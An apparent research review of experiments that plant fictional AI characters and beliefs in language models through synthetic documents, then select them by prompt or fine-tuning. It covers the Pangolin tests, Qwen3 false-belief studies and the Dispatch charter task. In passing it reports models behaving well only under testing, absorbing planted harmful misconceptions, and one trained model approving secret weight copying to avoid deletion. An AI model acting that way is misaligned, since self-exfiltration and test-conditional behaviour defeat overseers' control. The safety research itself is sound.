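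To check for imitation, experimenters ask the Assistant ordinary questions unrelated to Tavrin and count the summaries and the examples from clock repair in its answers. The rates should match those of a model that never saw the documents. If they are already higher, the documents may contain demonstrations, or the planted material may have become too prominent. The Apollo researchers recommend running checks like these several times during training. Repeated checks could also help experimenters decide when to stop, ideally once recall is good and before the markers start to appear in ordinary answers.

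Documents about the model under its own name need a different check, because the model may act on them immediately. If they describe something the model does only in certain circumstances, such as adding type hints during evaluations, the model should not do it elsewhere.

### Side effects of document training

The most familiar side effect of training on synthetic documents is that the model brings up the planted subject too often. Slocum and colleagues planted a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, and the model sometimes mentioned the drug when asked for general advice about a career in health policy. Ordinary text and the masked tag reduced such mentions without eliminating them. Without either safeguard, the training also shifted the model's internal activity on unrelated web pages, and words related to the planted claim could be read from the shift.

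The model may also confidently make things up. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, researchers planted one new fact and then asked about others that the model had never learned. It answered these more confidently than before, but no more accurately. Such a model might describe Tavrin's tastes in detail even if the documents never mention them, so recall questions should include some about traits that the experimenters never wrote down.

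Sutradhar and Roger measured a related loss. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, using real things, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up, such as a mineral called "orrenite". Qwen3-8B could tell real things from invented ones before training, but lost much of that ability after training on documents about a single false fact. This could matter a good deal for experiments with fictional assistants, since a model may treat Tavrin differently depending on whether it takes Tavrin to be a real product.

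Training on a planted fact can also shift other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but its unrelated beliefs changed too. An 8-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs didn't always change to fit the planted fact.

Chat models trained on documents may also lose the ability to end their replies properly. The Apollo researchers found that 2% to 10% of replies from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b began normally and then trailed off into random words or document-like text. This almost never happened with Kimi K2.5. Some of their trained models also did worse on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. A commenter on their post reported better results with Nemotron 3 120B when the documents came before chat fine-tuning. That model's behavior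 reflected what it had learned, and its abilities matched those of a comparison model.

A large set of synthetic documents on any subject could cause these problems. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model trained on the same number of documents about another invented subject, such as a fictional railway. Comparing with a model that had no such training would mix the effects of the character with the effects of training on synthetic documents.

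In one experiment, a researcher planted a claim about AI systems that might have been expected to change a model's behaviour widely. The 6,903 documents described a 2027 report by an invented research consortium, which concluded that certain advanced language models are moral persons. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B on these documents for three epochs, with no ordinary text mixed in, and the model then scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief.

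Training changed the model's behaviour much more on some subjects than on others. The researcher asked it 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user and defended the theft as payment for degrading work. After training, 38% of the answers sided with the AI, up from almost none. An automated auditor then held long conversations with the model in seven scenarios. In an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one about its own shutdown and one about deleting another AI, it behaved much as it had before training. The seventh scenario is hard to interpret because the model began making up the results of software tools.

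The audit ran only about five conversations per scenario, so it could easily have missed a modest change. Even so, the contrast suggests that the model had learned the claim well but acted on it only when cued with the subject. The researcher noticed that references to 2027 or to "long-horizon" models seemed to work as cues. A planted character could have the same limitation, with markers that appear only when a question resembles the documents, so the marker tests should include both questions that resemble them and questions that don't.

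Qwen3-32B also applied the report to itself, although the report covered 11 other systems and no selection stage had encouraged the model to do this. Documents about a fictional assistant could likewise affect how the Assistant describes itself before the experimenters have done anything to connect it to the character. The check for imitation should therefore include questions about the Assistant's nature as well as counts of its habits.

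## Selecting a planted character through the prompt

The simplest way to select a planted character is with a prompt. Once a model has learned about a character from documents, researchers can name the character in the prompt, or mention something that only the documents connect with it, and see how the model replies. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any knowledge of an invented character must come from the earlier training.

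Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Taken out of context*, and Pangolin was one of their characters. They wanted to know whether a model trained on descriptions of a safety test could later pass it without having seen an example, rather than to test persona accounts. This mattered to them because such a model might behave well only while developers were testing it. They used fictional chatbots to study a harmless version of the problem, in which a model is trained on descriptions of a chatbot's behavior and then has to behave that way itself.

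### Seven fictional chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each one a task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 base models on descriptions of all seven, but not on examples of the chatbots doing their tasks. Each test prompt then named a chatbot and the input it had received, without mentioning its task, and the model wrote the reply. Each chatbot was tested on 100 questions, and a reply counted only if it performed the right task correctly.

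In the first version, each chatbot had a single description, which appeared 300 times in the training data. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed the test, scoring at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. The model did slightly better after one pass through the data than after five.

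The researchers then replaced the 300 copies with 300 different wordings. They wrote five by hand, had ChatGPT produce the rest, and checked that none demonstrated the task. One was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". With these paraphrases, the same model scored 17%.

Word order may be part of the reason. Berglund and colleagues also noticed that training a model on a sentence of the form "this person was the mayor of that town" doesn't make it more likely to name the person when asked who the mayor was. A model learns the connection in one direction from a single sentence about Pangolin, while varied wordings put the name both before and after the task.

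Accuracy rose further, to an average of 37% for GPT-3, when the researchers added three more chatbots with the same kind of descriptions plus 50 examples of each one's behaviour. They wanted the model to learn from these three that descriptions predict behaviour, and to generalise to the seven chatbots that were only described. Without paraphrases, the examples didn't raise accuracy above the baseline.

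The 17% figure is more relevant to a test of persona accounts, because the test has to show whether models act out descriptions of chatbots without being trained to do so. The extra examples provide that training, although they don't reveal how Pangolin or Aardvark behaves in practice.

The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. These are the scores of the largest GPT-3 model with both paraphrases and extra examples:

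| Chatbot | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

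GPT-3 never answered in German as Pangolin on this version of the test, although Pangolin has become the standard illustration of out-of-context reasoning. Quokka is the easiest chatbot because its reply is a fixed phrase, which a model could produce by associating the phrase with the name. Even the smallest GPT-3 model gave that reply 60% of the time. Word association is a less convincing explanation for Aardvark, whose correct answers change with the country and don't appear in the descriptions. The two smallest GPT-3 models scored zero on Aardvark, the next one 40% and the largest 60%. Berglund and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate set of tasks and again found that larger models did better, so the trend doesn't depend on Quokka.

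### Remembering a character and acting like it

Even the smallest models learned to answer questions about what each chatbot does when the questions were phrased in ways they hadn't seen in training. Acting on the descriptions was harder, and small models were relatively worse at it. So testing whether a model recalls a description can't establish that a prompt will make it act as the character.

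Some models failed because they couldn't do the task itself. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't give it, even if it has understood what Aardvark does. To measure this effect, Berglund and colleagues put the instruction in the prompt, after a few worked examples of unrelated tasks. Models did consistently better than when they had to remember the task, but small models were still weaker. Anyone planting a character should therefore check that the model can show the marker trait when told to.

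The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. GPT-3's average score was 19% when the prompt looked like Python code and 42% when it followed the format of the extra examples, in which the chatbot first thinks about who it is. Adding an example of another chatbot at work was meant to hint that the model should act on what it had read, but it lowered scores, for one prompt from 34% to 8%. A planted character can therefore seem absent under one prompt even if it appears under another, so a negative result from a single format is weak evidence.

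Ordinary text in the training data was less of a problem. When web pages made up 80% of the data, accuracy fell only modestly.

### Selecting a chatbot by its maker

A prompt that names Pangolin makes clear which character the model should play. In a harder version of the test, the prompt referred to the chatbot only by its maker or by a technical feature, for example as the assistant from a company called Latent. Some documents linked Latent to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked Latent to German. To succeed, the model has to connect the maker (the cue trait) to German (the marker trait) through Pangolin.

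Models mostly failed, and the best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B, even though the researchers had added 200 documents per chatbot to teach the new links, along with further examples for the three demonstration chatbots. Scores on most tasks stayed close to zero. The exception was the German task, where GPT-3 models given one simple prompt format answered in German on most of the test questions. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, because the prompt was in English and shared no keywords with the documents about German.

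The argument is plausible, but swapping the chatbots' makers in a second version of the documents would make it stronger. Without that comparison, it's harder to rule out that training on hundreds of sentences about German made the model more likely to use German whenever a prompt mentioned an unfamiliar assistant.

### When the documents disagree

Real training data contains conflicting accounts, so Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model would learn which source to trust. They invented 60 chatbots and gave each two incompatible descriptions, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two publications. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots do.

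When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version for 98% of the remaining chatbots. It did so for all of them when the descriptions agreed with TechNews 90% of the time, and for 92% when they agreed 75% of the time. When the descriptions agreed with both sources equally often, the model gave the TechNews version for 60%, fairly close to an even split.

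Slocum and colleagues found that attributing a claim to famous or fictional people did not affect models' belief in it. This is compatible with the TechNews result, because TechNews had no reputation from pretraining and gained influence by agreeing with other documents in the same dataset. Experimenters could use a similar record of agreement to make a model favour one account of a character over another. However, the TechNews test measured only what the model recalled. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model would act on the more reliable description, but the early results were inconclusive.

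### Finding a hidden reward

The last experiment in *Taken out of context* combined a prompt with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever replies earn a reward. The researchers prepared two versions of LLaMA-7B. One had read about ten chatbots, including Pangolin. The other had read the same material with the descriptions of Pangolin removed, which changed less than 10% of the data. Both then had to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin would, for this reward:

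R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × German(y)

Here y is the reply, sentiment(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for how positive it is, and German(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German, so a model was unlikely to find the larger reward by accident.

Averaged over 50 runs of each version, the models trained on documents about Pangolin were answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, with a reward of 9.16. The models that hadn't been trained on those documents never learned to answer in German. They learned to write glowing reviews in English, and their reward levelled off at about 0.94.

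Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already gives occasionally. The descriptions seem to have made German replies just common enough to be reinforced. In the earlier test, with paraphrases and extra examples, LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time. That is enough when training rewards each German reply about ten times as much as a good English one. A planted character that rarely appears in response to a prompt may therefore still have a large effect on later training.

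German alone accounts for 8.8 of the 9.16 points, leaving about 0.36 for sentiment. The models had largely stopped writing positive reviews, although the sentiment classifier was trained on English reviews, so its scores for German ones may not be reliable.

After the training, the models also used more German when the prompt named other chatbots, but the increase was at least ten times smaller. Narwhal, which was supposed to speak Spanish in this experiment, answered in Spanish 0.15% of the time, up from 0.01%. The researchers see this as a faint sign that the model had learned a more general rule, to speak whatever language a chatbot's description calls for, but the increase is too small to be much evidence of that.

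### From behaviour back to the name

GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 are weak models by current standards, and they did little without a name in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the test by showing OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini the behaviour in the prompt and asking for the name.

The researchers used Pangolin, a version of Albatross that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and a new chatbot called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel. The models learned about each chatbot from 300 questions and answers that described it without imitating it. The researchers then gave the models a conversation in which the Assistant had already replied as one of the chatbots would, and asked for its name and a description of how it behaves.

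After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common choice, less than 1% of the time. This is a clear success, but GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time even with no earlier replies. The German replies therefore raised the odds of Pangolin from roughly 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1, a fairly small shift for a cue that fits only one of the three chatbots. The high starting point may come from the training format, in which the Assistant talked about the chatbots in ordinary conversations. A check for imitation before the selection stage should catch this sort of leak.

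GPT-4o didn't reliably name the other two characters, Albatross and Axolotl. After seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels, it called itself Axolotl less often than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three characters. Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write than Pangolin, but Imran and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because the model was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than the others'. A switch to German may be easier to notice than a preference for certain first letters.

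GPT-4o could have got from German to Pangolin in at least two ways. It might first recognise that the replies are in German and then recall which chatbot speaks German. Or training might have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's internal representations that German replies activate both at once. Imran and colleagues suggest questions that could separate the two, such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, or whether the model has the name of an amphibian. Answering them takes a further step of reasoning, which closeness alone doesn't provide. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers an even simpler explanation for some results of this kind, in which fine-tuning adds much the same vector to the model's activity whatever the prompt.

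### Predicting Qwen3 or being Qwen3

Pangolin has no connection to the models that play it. In 2026, researchers used Qwen3-32B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to test what happens when the planted character has the model's own name.

They wanted to distinguish between two hypotheses about chat models. According to the first, the model is still a predictor, which works out what a character called Qwen3 would say and writes that. Anthropic introduced the persona selection model similarly, by comparing a language model to an actor or author who can produce many characters. According to the second, post-training has turned the model into Qwen3, and no separate predictor remains behind the character.

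The difference matters for safety. If the model is simply Qwen3, Qwen3's values are the only ones developers need to understand and shape. But a predictor behind the character might have its own aims, which would be harder to detect or change.

To separate the hypotheses, the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 synthetic documents reporting that Qwen3 holds a false belief. In one case, the belief was that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase can work without lipoic acid, a helper molecule it needs. The documents gave the correct answer as well as the mistake. The researchers then asked the model about the enzyme under five conditions: with no system prompt, with a short one saying it was Qwen, with a long one resembling those of commercial assistants, with one saying it was Claude, and with one telling it to role-play as Qwen.

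A predictor should make the mistake as Qwen and avoid it as Claude. A model that simply is Qwen3, and is honest and helpful, should give the right answer whatever the name, because it knows the right answer. The Claude prompt also guards against a third possibility, that the documents have accidentally convinced the model of the false claim:

| Where the mistake appears | What it suggests |
|---|---|
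| Only when the prompt names Qwen | The model is predicting what Qwen3 would say |
| Under none of the prompts | The model gives the answer it takes to be true |
| Equally under all of the prompts | The documents have changed what the model takes to be true |

Each belief had eight questions about Qwen3's mistake and eight about the subject itself. The model answered each question four times, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

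### Harmless and harmful mistakes

The model learned the claim about Qwen3 well enough to report, under every system prompt, that Qwen models get lipoic acid wrong. It made the mistake itself less consistently, though more often under the prompts that named Qwen than under the Claude prompt or with no prompt, and most often when told to role-play. In one answer as Qwen, it denied that the enzyme needs lipoic acid and invented a chemical mechanism to explain why. As Claude, it gave the textbook account. The researchers chose these two answers as especially clear examples.

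The same pattern appeared with two other obscure errors in biochemistry, one about carnitine and one about which metal the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses. There were two exceptions. The model hardly ever made the error about haemoglobin, even as Qwen, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen. The myth is common in pretraining data, so the new documents may have made it more prominent in general without tying it to one character.

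The model adopted harmful mistakes much less readily than harmless ones. One set of documents described Qwen3 as believing that nickel carbonyl, a very poisonous gas, forms only under industrial conditions, although it can also form at room temperature. The model made this mistake, and false claims about diethyl ether and hydrofluoric acid, less often than the harmless mistakes. When the false belief was that laundry detergent pods are safe to eat, only the role-play prompt had much effect.

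The researchers also planted habits. After training on documents in which Qwen refuses harmless questions about China, the model refused such questions more often when answering as Qwen. It also picked up the habit of using the name "Thorne". Results for flattery were less clear. Two sets of documents described Qwen as exploiting flaws in its training tasks either more or less. Under the short Qwen prompt, the model's flattery of users' political views rose or fell depending on which set it was trained on, while under the Claude prompt it stayed about the same. But the two sets made little difference under the long Qwen prompt, which is the most realistic one.

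Another test trained the model on 11 facts that postdate its original training data, including the death of Pope Francis and the result of the 2024 US presidential election. If the model answers as Qwen by predicting what a Qwen3 with the earlier cutoff would say, it should sometimes decline to answer despite this training. It declined 5% of the time under the short Qwen prompt and 6% under the long one, compared with 2% when answering as Claude and 0% with no system prompt. When told to role-play as Qwen, it declined 17% of the time.

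These differences are in the direction the predictor hypothesis implies, but they are small compared with the effect of learning the facts. Before training, the model refused between 36% and 56% of the time, depending on the prompt. After learning the answers, it usually gave them, whichever character it was supposed to be.

### How far the results separate the hypotheses

The researchers concluded that Qwen3-32B behaves like a predictor to some extent, but that "just being Qwen3" describes it better in most cases. They had thought it plausible that the model would adopt the false beliefs much more strongly, and considered the result negative.

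The gap between harmless and harmful mistakes could come from either an honest assistant or a pure predictor. An honest assistant that cares about its users should be especially reluctant to mislead them about poison. A predictor with no other information about Qwen3 should follow the documents in both cases, but everything else the model has learned about Qwen3 suggests a careful assistant. A Qwen3 that gives deadly advice therefore has a lower prior than one that is wrong about an obscure enzyme, and the model needs stronger evidence to predict it.

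Another possibility, suggested by a commenter on the study, is that the model predicts what Qwen3 would say and then suppresses anything false or harmful, because post-training has heavily penalised such statements. That model would still be a predictor, but it would look like an honest assistant in these tests. The commenter recommended planting traits that post-training is unlikely to have penalised, such as favourite colours or activities. The habit of saying "Thorne" is close to such a trait, and the model did adopt it as Qwen. This slightly favours the commenter's view, but it is only one example.

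Without a system prompt, Qwen3-32B made the mistake less often than under the Qwen prompts. This is harder to reconcile with a simple predictor, because Qwen3-32B is Qwen3 by default, and a model that predicts its own character should make Qwen3's mistakes even when the prompt gives no name. The documents seem to have attached the false belief to the name "Qwen" more than to the Assistant itself. In other experiments too, using a model's own name may not be enough to link the planted character to the model's default behaviour.

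Reasoning before answering also made the mistake less likely. Under the two Qwen prompts, the model needed more than 3,000 training steps to reach the score it reached by step 500 when it answered immediately. Perhaps the reasoning gave it a chance to recall the correct chemistry, which the documents had also taught it.

Examining a model's internals can help to distinguish playing a character from sharing its beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin and Aristotle, and five typical people of past eras. They then used a probe to measure how strongly the model internally represented various false statements as true. The person being played would have believed some of these statements, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and rejected others.

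With a system prompt, the model identified as the character every time. For all 15 characters, the probe rated falsehoods the character believed as less false than those the character would have rejected, so the prompt had some effect on the model's internal representation of truth, but it was shallow. Even fine-tuning on 300 replies in character moved the believed falsehoods only 5% of the way from the model's typical false statement to its typical true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended these beliefs only 14% of the time. Fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment moved false claims about historical atrocities much further, 28% of the way.

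This fits the picture of an actor who keeps track of the truth while speaking a character's lines. It isn't conclusive, because the probes may respond to something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The characters also came from ordinary pretraining. Researchers could use the same kind of probe on Qwen3-32B while it denies that the enzyme needs lipoic acid. A low truth score for the denial would suggest that the model was playing a part, while a high score would suggest that it had come to believe the denial when answering as Qwen.

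### Documents in the prompt

The researchers also put the documents about Qwen3 in the prompt instead of training on them. They included random selections of up to 30,000 tokens, asked a trivial question about whether the documents were all in English, and then asked about the enzyme. The model again learned that Qwen3 makes the mistake, but it didn't make the mistake itself under any system prompt. With documents about refusing questions on China, the model unexpectedly scored higher for such refusals as Claude than as Qwen.

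The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model less likely to pick up odd behaviour from a prompt, and they admit that the set-up was rather awkward. The documents also included the correct answer, which probably made the model less likely to repeat the error.

Prompts can influence Qwen3-32B in other circumstances. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, which planted a report on the moral status of AI, also tested putting a summary of the report in the prompt. On the questions about an AI that had stolen from its user, the summary produced more sympathy for the AI than training on thousands of documents did. But the summary presented the report's conclusion as a finding, whereas the documents about Qwen3 presented Qwen3's belief as an error.

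Beliefs that come from a prompt also tend to be easier to dislodge. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents, each preceded by a statement of the relevant fact, so that it would learn to treat facts listed in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but several turns of argument still dislodged the trained model's beliefs more easily than those of models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

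### The name as an instruction

The main worry about the Qwen3 results is that a name in a system prompt may act as an instruction. Companies that build products on chat models often give the assistant a new name and personality, and developers train their models to adopt them. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, for example, allow businesses to have it play a custom character. A model with similar training could treat "You are Qwen" as a request to behave like the Qwen described in its training data. It would then be following an instruction, as would a model that simply is an obliging assistant.

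The role-play prompt, which is explicitly an instruction, had the strongest effect on both the lipoic acid mistake and the refusals. The short Qwen prompt may be a weaker version of the same request, an explanation the researchers consider very plausible. The same problem affects any experiment that selects a character by name, including the original tests with Pangolin, although GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 were base models not trained to follow instructions.

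The distinction matters a great deal for a test of persona accounts, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict how a commercial assistant will behave, because such assistants usually run with a long system prompt that states their name. The researchers propose using context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a system prompt as it would with one. They would use it to make the model believe that it is a particular character, then ask about the enzyme again without the prompt. If the mistake still followed the character, an instruction in the prompt could no longer explain it.

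## Selecting a planted character through later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can select a character without naming it, so the name can't act as an instruction. The persona selection model's main claim is about this kind of training, so these experiments test it more directly than prompts can.

### Two kinds of dispatcher

The most detailed results come from Baines and colleagues. In their task, called Dispatch, AI clerks in an invented world of trading ships decide which crew gets each trading run. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, and another describes clerks who maximise profit by hiring the crew with the lowest total quote. The models that wrote the documents were not instructed to mention the rival rule, even to reject it.

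Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. Among the crews that qualify, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, and three more rules break ties. The charter never mentions cost, so the researchers could make the two motives agree or disagree by changing only the prices.

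In one training example, five crews bid for a run with a difficulty of 4. Only Kest, with a skill of 5, is good enough. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, followed by a crew called Uvara at 510. Both motives lead to choosing Kest, and the Assistant's whole reply is one line assigning it the run. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the example would become a conflict case, because the charter would still require choosing Kest while a profit-maximiser would choose Uvara.

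The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters. One copy, the charter model, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about charter-following clerks (about 47.5 million tokens, repeated four times), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The profit model was trained the same way on documents about profit-maximising clerks, and a control model was trained only on ordinary text. All three then went through the same short chat training and the same 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, in which both motives always led to the same decision. The test consisted of 3,000 decisions where the motives conflicted, using prompt layouts that were not in the training.

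The charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%. Since the demonstrations were identical, the difference must come from the documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with conflict cases that the Assistant resolved in favour of one motive. The table gives the percentage of decisions for the charter's crew, followed by the percentage for the cheapest crew:

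| Documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| None (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an answer that the grading program couldn't read. For the profit model with extra profit examples, 38% of answers were unreadable, so that cell is hard to compare with the others.

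The 164 examples cut the charter model's loyalty to the charter from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's loyalty to profit from 92% to 46%. The profit model still chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the charter's crew, so Baines and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a reversal in both directions.

Smaller models gave similar results, except that the documents had no effect on the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B, trained on the same quantity of documents, followed the planted motive 75% of the time when it was the charter and 84% when it was profit. When 2% of the demonstrations went against the planted motive, these figures fell to 5% and 17%. More documents helped only slightly. When the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on a billion tokens about the charter, it followed the charter 89% of the time after ambiguous demonstrations and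 17% of the time when 2% of them favoured profit. Most of these figures come from a single training run per condition, so small differences mean little.

### The arithmetic of 164 examples

Bayes' rule, as Marks and colleagues apply it to characters, easily explains the first result. Both kinds of clerk are equally likely to produce the ambiguous demonstrations, so adding more of them doesn't change the ratio of the two clerks' probabilities set by the documents.

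The demonstrations do train the model away from behavior that fits neither character, such as choosing at random. Before seeing any, the charter model chose the charter's crew in only 33% of cases and the cheapest crew in 14%. It chose another crew in 26% and gave an unreadable answer in another 26%. After the demonstrations, it chose another crew in 3% of cases and gave an unreadable answer in 1%. Neutral examples can therefore bring out a planted motive by removing the alternatives to both characters and by teaching the model how to do the task.

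Conflicting examples are different. Suppose that a profit-maximising clerk chooses the cheapest crew 95% of the time in conflict cases, and that a charter-following clerk does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each example in favour of profit then multiplies the odds by 19. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so in log odds the evidence from all the examples, in units called nats, is:

164 × ln 19 ≈ 483 nats

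The charter-following clerk would need prior odds of about 10²¹⁰ to 1 to remain as likely as its rival after this, and no set of documents could plausibly provide them. The charter model's choices after ambiguous training correspond to odds of only 90 to 7, or about 2.6 nats. A single conflicting example should therefore have made the rival more likely, and two or three should have made it nearly certain.

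The reversal therefore doesn't count against selection. On these assumptions, a model that kept following the charter would have been much harder to explain with the persona selection model. But the reversal isn't evidence for selection either, since any account on which models learn from examples predicts it. The evidence for selection comes from the ambiguous demonstrations, where the examples alone couldn't determine which motive the model adopted.

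After 483 nats of evidence, the probability of the losing character should be practically zero. Yet the two models still followed their planted motives 13% and 46% of the time, which needs explaining.

Much of the 13% is probably error, because the control model, which had never read about the charter, also chose the charter's crew 5% of the time after the same training. In Gemma 3 27B, the charter documents left no advantage. The model trained on them chose the charter's crew 5% of the time, and its control did so 10% of the time. Error probably explains a smaller share of the 46%, because the corresponding control chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time. However, this is the only case in which Baines and colleagues saw significant resistance to the conflicting examples, and it comes from one training run. They trained only the charter model on a billion tokens, so they couldn't check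 whether resistance in the profit model grows with the number of documents.

If the 46% is real, it suggests that the model treats 164 examples as much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. This would fit Bigelow and colleagues' finding that evidence in a prompt grows more slowly than the number of examples. The Dispatch demonstrations were also far from independent, because a program generated them all from a limited set of layouts and the same two rules.

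A weaker version of the Bayesian account could allow for this by discounting the evidence. It would still predict that the documents and the examples contribute separately to the log odds, so the log-odds gap between a trained model and its control should be the same with and without the conflicting examples. This nearly holds for the profit documents, which multiplied the odds of a profit-seeking choice by about 12 after ambiguous training and by about 10 after the examples favouring the charter. It is doubtful for the charter documents, whose factor fell from about 19 to 3. Errors may hide part of the charter documents' effect, because a model that makes mistakes 5% of the time can't show odds much more extreme than 19 to 1.

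### What the mixed results reveal about the character

A further test varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest crew. In the main experiments, it cost about one and a half times as much on average. The charter model's choices hardly depended on this difference after fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, its preference for the charter's crew fell sharply as that crew became more expensive.

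The remaining 13% is sensitive to price, which fits better with a profit-maximiser who sometimes misjudges close quotes, or with a clerk who weighs the rules against the money. Neither set of documents describes a clerk who makes that trade-off. If the model instead acted as a charter-following clerk in about one conversation in eight and as a profit-maximiser in the rest, price should make no difference to the 13%, because the charter ignores it.

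The researchers also tried a mixture in which 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Most of the documents' influence disappeared. If fine-tuning only selected between the two planted clerks, that influence would have remained intact, because the conflicting examples cancel out.

A Bayesian can explain this by adding a third candidate that nobody planted, a clerk who chooses either way half the time. With an error rate of 5%, either planted clerk would make about 82 mistakes in 1,638 conflict cases, but the examples would require about 819. The third clerk predicts the same examples better by about 1,360 nats, so the model should switch from both planted characters to this one. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the test, because planting characters was supposed to fix the candidates in advance and this one was added after the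 result.

It is also unclear how far Dispatch tests characters rather than rules for a task. The documents describe AI clerks with a defining aim, but the test measures only how the model assigns crews. A model could follow the charter because it has learned that assignments work that way in the documents' world, without identifying with a clerk. Reminding models based on Gemma 3 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, didn't significantly increase charter-following. It rose only when the prompt listed the rules. Adding phrases such as "AI dispatch clerk online" to a smaller model's training replies had no strong effect either. These cues should have helped more if the models had associated the charter mainly with the clerk's character.

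Unrelated training can also weaken a planted value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on similar content in question-and-answer form. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals. Examples unrelated to compassion should not favour a compassionate assistant over an indifferent one, or the reverse. Either the later training weakened what the model had learned, or the ordinary replies favoured a generic assistant in a way the Bayesian description leaves out.

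### Other planted values and other models

Because Dispatch is one artificial task, Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues. One set of documents explained the Assistant's cheese preferences by affordability, and the other by pro-American values. In the later fine-tuning examples, the Assistant expressed the preferences without giving the reasons.

Documents about affordability might make a model value affordability even without fine-tuning on cheese. Evidence of selection therefore requires the documents and the fine-tuning to produce more of the value together than they do separately. Baines and colleagues tested for this extra effect in six models, with both sets of documents. It was clearly present in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and not statistically significant in five. In three of the models, training on the American documents produced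 stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples than with them.

These results make the cheese experiment less convincing but don't overturn it. Half of the cases did show the extra effect, and the replication used a different method of generating answers and only approximated the original data. But the same documents and examples can work well in one model and fail in another. Mistral's Nemo showed the largest effect for affordability and none for America, while Llama did the reverse.

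The same comparison favours Dispatch. Before the demonstrations, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 17 percentage points over the control, from 16% to 33%. After the demonstrations, they raised it by 53 points. For the profit documents, the difference grew from 23 points to 37. Part of this growth comes from answers becoming readable, because the control model's answers were unreadable 57% of the time before the demonstrations.

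The replication also covered a more realistic experiment from the same work, in which the documents explained a specification of how an AI should behave and the fine-tuning examples followed it. The test put the model in situations where it could take harmful actions as an agent. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With the documents, the misalignment score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.06 with no bad examples to 0.31 with 2% and 0.67 with 20%, which is about the original chat model's score before this training. Without the documents, the score was 0.65 with 2% bad examples.

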